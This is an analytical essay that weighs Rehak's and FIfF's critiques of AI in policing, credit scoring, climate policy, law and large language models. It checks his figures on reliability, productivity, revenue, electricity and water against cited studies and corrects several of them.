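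This refutes the claim that such a system is neutral, but not that it is accurate. Once somebody has decided what to count, others can check how well the software forecasts it. The purpose also narrows the choice of what to count, since a patrol car outside a bank does little against fraud inside it. The Landeskriminalamt NRW faced this choice when it wanted to forecast burglaries of businesses. There was no binding definition, and the obvious one, every burglary that isn't of a home, put a break-in at a metalworks in the same class as one at a garden shed. The staff had to write their own definition before they could calculate anything.

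Such choices can do great harm when the software ranks people instead of places. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal Rehak also cites. Its model for selecting which applications to check treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

### Accurate or fair

Rehak thinks that research on fair AI often fails because it treats unfairness as a deviation from an objectively correct result. He gives the example of a system that grants credit based on income. In his view, a mathematically correct system would reproduce the pay gap between women and men, and making it fair would make it mathematically incorrect.

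Some invented numbers show what he means. A bank can make 100 loans, and 100 men and 100 women apply. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women have a high income. Among both men and women, 90% of applicants with a high income would repay, and 60% of those with a low income. If the bank lends to everyone with a high income, 60 men and 40 women get loans, and it can expect 10 defaults. If it wants to lend to 50 men and 50 women, it must replace 10 high-income men with 10 low-income women. It can then expect 13 defaults, 9 among the 90 high-income borrowers and 4 among the 10 low-income borrowers.

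Researchers on fairness would first ask which kind of fairness Rehak means. Lending by income is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates. It is also unfair if men and women who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, because 54 of the 78 such men (69%) get one but only 36 of the 72 such women (50%). But it is fair if approved men and women should be equally likely to repay, because 90% of each group do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups repay at the same rate or the prediction is perfect. This supports Rehak, who himself says that many definitions of fairness contradict each other and that people have to negotiate which one applies.

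The profit a lender gives up to be fair also depends on how fairness is defined. Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated this from American credit scores in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A lender would keep about 70% of its maximum profit if it approved all racial groups at the same rate, and about 93% if people who would repay had the same chance of approval in every group.

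Rehak's either-or also fails because the bank wants to know who will repay, and income is only a rough guide to that. Suppose that half of the low-income applicants in the example have a flawless payment record, and that 95% of these would repay. The bank then does best by lending first to those with flawless records, who are 20 men and 30 women. It can choose the other 50 borrowers at random from the high-income applicants, which gives on average 30 men and 20 women. In total, it lends to 50 men and 50 women and expects only 7.5 defaults. These figures are chosen to come out evenly, and real ones rarely will, but they show that a more accurate system can also be fairer. Such a system does not change the pay gap itself, which is a matter for employers and legislators.

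### Who sets the goal

Rehak calls the idea of "apolitical optimisation" circular. Software can only optimise once somebody has specified what counts as an improvement and which means are acceptable, and people in a political dispute disagree about those things. Anyone who expects AI to settle the dispute therefore assumes that it will produce the agreement it needs before it can start.

He compares three uses. In a factory, software can analyse a machine's vibrations and warn that a part is about to fail. Hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method, so the factory can simply start using it. In a school, everyone wants pupils to learn more, but people argue about software that adapts lessons to each pupil, because it needs extensive data on pupils' behaviour and friendships and changes what teachers do. In government, people disagree even about the goal, because they differ about what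 makes a decision better.

Most people want less crime, but PredPol's daily maps are based on the assumption that police patrols are the way to reduce it. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts combined crime data with land-use data and found that many serious assaults were happening on vacant lots. According to The Markup, community groups used the results to turn some lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organisation used them to decide where to build.

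Rehak goes too far when he says that AI cannot help solve political questions such as how to end world hunger. He accepts that it can calculate scenarios, but it can also help with the negotiation he calls for. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft joint statements for groups in Britain who disagreed about political issues. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. They still decided for themselves what to endorse, so the experiment does not support the idea of optimisation without politics.

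### Climate: information or power

According to Rehak, the claim that AI will stop climate change rests on this same idea and on a second one, that the world has done too little because it knows too little. Leaving aside the resources that AI itself consumes, he answers the first idea with an example. If software calculated that a car-free city was best, people would immediately ask how its makers had weighed parking against parks, or drivers' convenience against cyclists' safety, and would return to the same debate as before.

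Against the second idea, he argues that more data mostly shows known problems such as deforestation and rising emissions in greater detail. He attributes the lack of action to who holds economic and political power. For example, one of his sources, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), showed that the oil company's own scientists had forecast warming accurately for decades, while the company publicly cast doubt on such forecasts.

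A more recent case also supports him. The United Nations Environment Programme uses satellites and AI to find large methane leaks, and it notifies the governments and companies concerned. *An Eye on Methane* (2024) reports that they responded to about 1% of these notifications. The information was new, precise and addressed to somebody who could act on it, but that was still not enough.

But Rehak's contrast between information and power leaves out invention. The price of solar power fell by about 90% in the 2010s, which made climate policy easier even though its opponents had not been defeated. AI that helps to find a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel could do the same. Rehak acknowledges that AI has many useful applications in this field, so his argument is effective against the claim that AI is sufficient, but much weaker against the claim that it could matter a great deal.

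### What FIfF has backed, and the law

On 23 September 2024, FIfF and 19 other organisations, among them Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club, wrote to the members of the Bundestag about the use of AI by the police. The letter appears in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen euphorischen Erwartungen und dystopischen Szenarien* (2024). The government wanted to let two federal police forces search the whole internet for matches to the faces and voices of suspects and wanted persons. It also wanted to give the federal migration office a similar power to establish people's identity, without any suspicion of a crime. The signatories argued that such searches require enormous databases of everybody's faces, which the EU's AI Act prohibits. They asked the Bundestag to oppose every form of remote biometric identification and also rejected what they called excessive ideas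 for automated data analysis.

Their legal argument is strong for faces, because the AI Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. The Act has no equivalent ban for voices. The Bundestag passed the package in October 2024. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, stopped the new police powers, but the new power for the migration office became law. The interior ministry revived the plan for the police in 2025.

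FIfF's demand goes further than the AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025. The Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each exception needs a basis in national law and, except in urgent cases, prior approval by a court or an independent authority. The Act allows searches of recorded footage under certain conditions. Member states may pass stricter laws, as the signatories wanted Germany to do.

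The Act also bans AI that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover most of the systems described above, because they predict where crimes will occur. The German ones used only data about places, according to an older policy brief by the think tank interface. Credit scoring is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which FIfF opposed, set out to postpone them to December 2027. Data protection law already limits credit scoring. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

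Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set the main limits on police data analysis on 16 February 2023, when it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link and search their stored data automatically. Hesse was doing so with software from the American company Palantir. The court held that such analysis intrudes on people's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because it can reveal new information about them. The more data the police include and the more powerful their method, the stronger their reason must be. Far-reaching analysis requires a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. Neither law set this requirement, so the court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

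The court did not forbid Palantir's software, and police in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia use it too. But the court's reasoning gives FIfF a stronger argument than Rehak's doubts about prediction, because his objection weakens as the software improves, while the court's test requires stricter limits on better software.

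## Large language models and the 2026 hearing in North Rhine-Westphalia

On 5 March 2026, Rehak gave evidence on AI infrastructure to a commission of inquiry of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. He appeared as a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute, not for FIfF, and the institute published his statement in July with a note that it reflects the author's own views. *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* ("Disproportionate AI?") (Rehak, 2026) weighs the benefits of generative AI against its drawbacks. He argues that its output is unreliable, that nobody has found a working business model for it, and that its data centres consume huge amounts of electricity and water. He would rather the state spent its money on alternative cloud services and open standards.

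### Form and knowledge

Rehak contrasts symbolic systems, which store a fact as an explicit entry such as capital(Germany) = Berlin, with language models, which have only weights from which they compute what is likely to come next. Given "The capital of Germany is", a language model might compute a probability of 96% for "Berlin", 2% for "a" and less for everything else (the numbers are invented). In his 2025 paper, Rehak therefore calls LLMs "formal language models, not knowledge models". He argues that they reproduce relations between words, so truth is not a criterion for their answers and cannot easily become one.

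Rehak's best example is the case of Martin Bernklau, a journalist who had often reported on trials for child abuse. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described Bernklau as a convicted abuser. Rehak thinks this happened because Bernklau's name had regularly appeared near mentions of such crimes in published texts.

The first stage of training fits this description. For each word in the training texts, the model incurs a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.04 if the model gave "Berlin" 96% and 3.9 if it gave "Berlin" 2%. The formula does not measure truth, so a model trained on texts that named Bonn would learn to answer "Bonn". But the network may still learn more than which words occur together. Training texts also contain arithmetic problems, and no collection contains all of them. A network that can multiply will predict the digits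 after "417 × 38 =" better than one that has merely seen many digits.

Researchers can look inside a network to see which of these it has learned. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had one of Anthropic's models complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". They found activity that represented Texas, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts rather than just repeating a word that often appears near "Dallas".

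Rehak's claim that truth cannot easily become a criterion was out of date by the time of the hearing. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this raised a model's score on a mathematics competition for American school pupils from 15.6% to 71.0%. This training rewards correct answers, however unusual their wording. It needs a quick and dependable check, which exists for equations and computer programs but not for most questions about politics or the news.

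In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rehak's 2025 paper describes the output of LLMs as "variations of a statistical average text". This proof could not have been a variation of an earlier one, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

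### What the news tests measured

Rehak's main evidence of unreliability comes from broadcasters. In December 2024, the BBC opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them about the news. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025). *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that they found significant problems in 51% of the answers and at least some problem in nine out of ten. Rehak reports the 51% correctly but wrongly says that Apple took part in the test, probably because the article he cites mentions an earlier controversy over Apple's own news summaries.

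The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, repeated the test on a larger scale in May and June 2025. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. The results also allow a rough comparison with the BBC's first test:

| | BBC, December 2024 | BBC, mid-2025 | All 22 broadcasters, mid-2025 |
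|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 | 2,709 |
| Any significant problem | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Significant problem with accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Significant problem with context | 22% | 13% | 14% |

Rehak told the parliament that 40% of the answers in the EBU's test were false, twice the EBU's figure for significant accuracy problems. Poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, was the most common fault and affected 31% of answers. Rehak's figure probably comes from a Deutsche Welle article, reprinted in NUNS's *Artificial intelligence*, which states that chatbots make up as much as 40% of their answers. His wording closely resembles the article's. The article also lists Claude among the chatbots, although the EBU did not test it.

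Even the correct figures don't give a general error rate for LLMs, because results varied by assistant and by question. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, and the other three in 30% to 37%. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Many errors came from old information. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

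Rehak compares chatbots with an ideal of accuracy, but people who stop using them will use something else. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

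He is more convincing when he says that wrong answers tend to go unnoticed, because people ask a chatbot when they don't know the answer. He therefore recommends LLMs for work that users can judge for themselves, such as restructuring a draft, and for open-ended tasks such as collecting ideas. The warning matters more as people start to use chatbots for news. A Reuters Institute survey, cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), found that 10% of respondents now do so.

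Rehak also believes that such errors stem from the statistical design of LLMs and that it is unclear how to limit them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) partly attributes them to how developers score answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, so it is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model does better to admit ignorance. Changing the scoring can therefore reduce confident inventions, though it can't supply missing facts.

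The best models of late 2026 still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. An office that handles thousands of similar cases needs that consistency, so Rehak's caution is still justified on this point.

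### Programming and agents

For programming, Rehak relies on a trial by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large software projects that they knew well. The developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. This result, which Rehak quotes correctly, is a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much time they save.

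METR has since repeated the experiment with newer tools and obtained different results, which it published in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), shortly before the hearing. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, but METR thought both probably understated the time saved, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

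METR's tests of AI systems working alone show a much larger change. METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A system that fails half the time is not reliable in Rehak's sense, but it can be very useful to someone who can tell when it has failed.

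Rehak claims that neither agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, nor reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, change the basic problem. He says benefits and problems grow equally. That would be true if nobody checked the steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a test catches 95% of the errors and the system corrects them, it completes all 100 correctly about 95% of the time. Rehak cites such a case, but only as a sign that people expect further progress. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system's kernel. Carlini wrote tests for the agents instead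 of correcting their code.

In issue 1/2026 of FIfF-Kommunikation, Merchant describes using AI to write code that she could not yet check. After the developers' congress, while still at school, she wanted to train a program to move a dinosaur's body, hoping to learn how the animal might have used it. Within a couple of hours, AI gave her a row of grey rectangles that wriggled towards a yellow circle. It had advised her to work in two dimensions and begin with a spine, and she had left those decisions to it. She then tried an online tutorial without AI, got lost in that too, and gave up for months.

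The editorial quotes her disappointment with the code, but she later asked ChatGPT specific questions about code she had written herself and found that she understood it. When she went back to the dinosaur, she asked how to structure a script instead of asking for the script itself, and made a simple dinosaur that could crawl. She concludes that AI is a "blind instructor", useful to a learner who chooses the direction, and that she would probably have given up without it. Merchant says she made the tone more positive to suit the magazine that then rejected her, so the ending may be rosier than her actual view.

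An experiment supports her distinction. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did better than people who had the assistant write the code. Rehak warned the parliament that AI is taking over the junior tasks on which new developers learn, and this result supports his warning better than the studies of speed he cites.

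### Revenue and losses

Rehak says that no business model for generative AI is in sight. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who admitted in 2019 that the company had no revenue and no idea how it might earn any, and adds that little has apparently changed since. But OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Growth may also be slowing, as annualized revenue reportedly stayed at about $50 billion for two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, Fortune, December 2026).

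So customers will pay for the product, but not yet enough to cover the company's costs. This is more worrying if OpenAI loses money on every answer, because growth alone would not make it profitable. If it instead earns a little on each answer and loses money developing the next model, it can cut its losses by developing less. The totals don't show which is the case.

Rehak has better evidence that the wider economy has gained little so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in several countries, and more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. US productivity hasn't leapt either. Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, which is at the low end of growth rates over the past two years, according to *Nonfarm business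 productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). Firms often need years to reorganise around a new technology, so the gains may still come. But a state that subsidises data centres now is making a bet, as Rehak says, and if the gains don't come, taxpayers will share the losses with investors.

### Electricity and water

Rehak states that writing a 100-word e-mail with ChatGPT, including a few rounds of correction, uses about 140 watt-hours (Wh). He gives no source, but the number matches an estimate for GPT-4 that the *Washington Post* published in 2024 with researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Later figures are far lower. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Gemini, including cooling and idle machines. Altman gave 0.34 Wh for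 an average ChatGPT query in 2025, without explaining how OpenAI had calculated it. At these rates, an e-mail that takes four prompts would need roughly 1 to 1.4 Wh, so Rehak's figure is at least a hundred times too high.

Both figures come from companies with an interest in low numbers, and they describe short exchanges. Longer tasks use much more energy. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), the software developer Simon Couch estimated that a typical session with a coding agent uses 41 Wh. Rehak also says that reasoning can multiply a model's energy use by 500. That is an extreme case from Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's *AI Energy Score v2* (2025), which reported an average increase of about 30 times.

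Rehak's water figure, by contrast, is too low by a factor of 1,000. He writes that Microsoft used 7.8 million litres in 2023, twice as much as in 2022. That would fill about three Olympic swimming pools, a tiny share of the 175 billion litres he gives for all the world's data centres. Microsoft's *2024 Environmental Sustainability Report* gives 7.8 million cubic metres, which is 7.8 billion litres. The increase over 2022 was about 22%. Rehak also presents a 48% rise in Google's greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2023 as a rise in energy consumption, although the title of a news report cited in his own 2024 article in FIfF-Kommunikation makes clear that it refers to emissions.

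None of these mistakes removes the problem he wants the parliament to consider, which is the total consumption of data centres and where it occurs. Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the world total. They already use over 20% of Ireland's electricity and, by Rehak's figures, about a quarter of Frankfurt's. Data centres can overload a local grid even if their global share is small, and a state government has to plan for its own grid and rivers.

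### Rebound, caps and priorities

The commission asked Rehak how to prevent more efficient AI from increasing total consumption. Economists call such an increase a rebound effect. If the energy per answer halves and people ask for 50% more answers, total consumption falls by a quarter. If they ask for three times as many as before, because answers have become cheaper and companies build them into more products, it rises by half. In his 2025 paper, Rehak gives the example of AI that makes data centres cheaper to cool, which makes it profitable to build more of them.

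Google's figures fit this pattern. The company reports that the energy needed for a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Efficiency alone did not stop the growth, but these figures don't prove that efficiency caused it, since demand for AI was rising anyway and the data centres also run search, video and other services.

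Rehak concludes that the state needs to set absolute caps on consumption and emissions. He also wants taxes on each operation, disclosure duties, a preference for small models, and limits on water use per unit of computing to stop operators from saving electricity by evaporating more water. But he regards these measures as additions to a cap, not alternatives. His logic is sound, because under a cap greater efficiency allows more answers but no more total consumption.

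However, the EU's emissions trading system already caps what power stations may emit, so another data centre in Germany should in principle raise the price of permits without raising total emissions. The system does not limit water use, land use or the load on local grids, so a state cap could add something in those areas. Operators might respond by building in a neighbouring state or country, which would still protect the Rhineland's water but do little to reduce water use worldwide.

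Within the cap, Rehak would allocate computing power by priority, with climate research and medicine near the top and entertainment near the bottom. He is wary of marketing because successful advertising also leads people to consume more of other things. Such a ranking is feasible for a public machine like JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich, because researchers state their purpose when they apply for computing time. It is much harder for a commercial chatbot that serves both doctors and advertisers. To tell their requests apart, the operator would have to inspect what people type, which FIfF would oppose more strongly than most organisations. Ranking customers instead of prompts would avoid this, but some customers, such as hospitals, use computing power for both medicine and advertising.

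Rehak went further in the 2024 article, which FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted from another journal. He argued that nobody should use AI where ordinary statistics give similar results, and that it was hard to see why LLMs should exist at all, since people largely used them for misinformation, surveillance and creating desires. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found otherwise. Nearly 80% of the large sample of conversations it classified were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Rehak acknowledged some benefits, and wanted the public to negotiate whether they outweighed the drawbacks, preferably without the AI industry taking part. The public would still need the industry's figures on energy and water, which is a good argument for the disclosure duties he proposed to the parliament.
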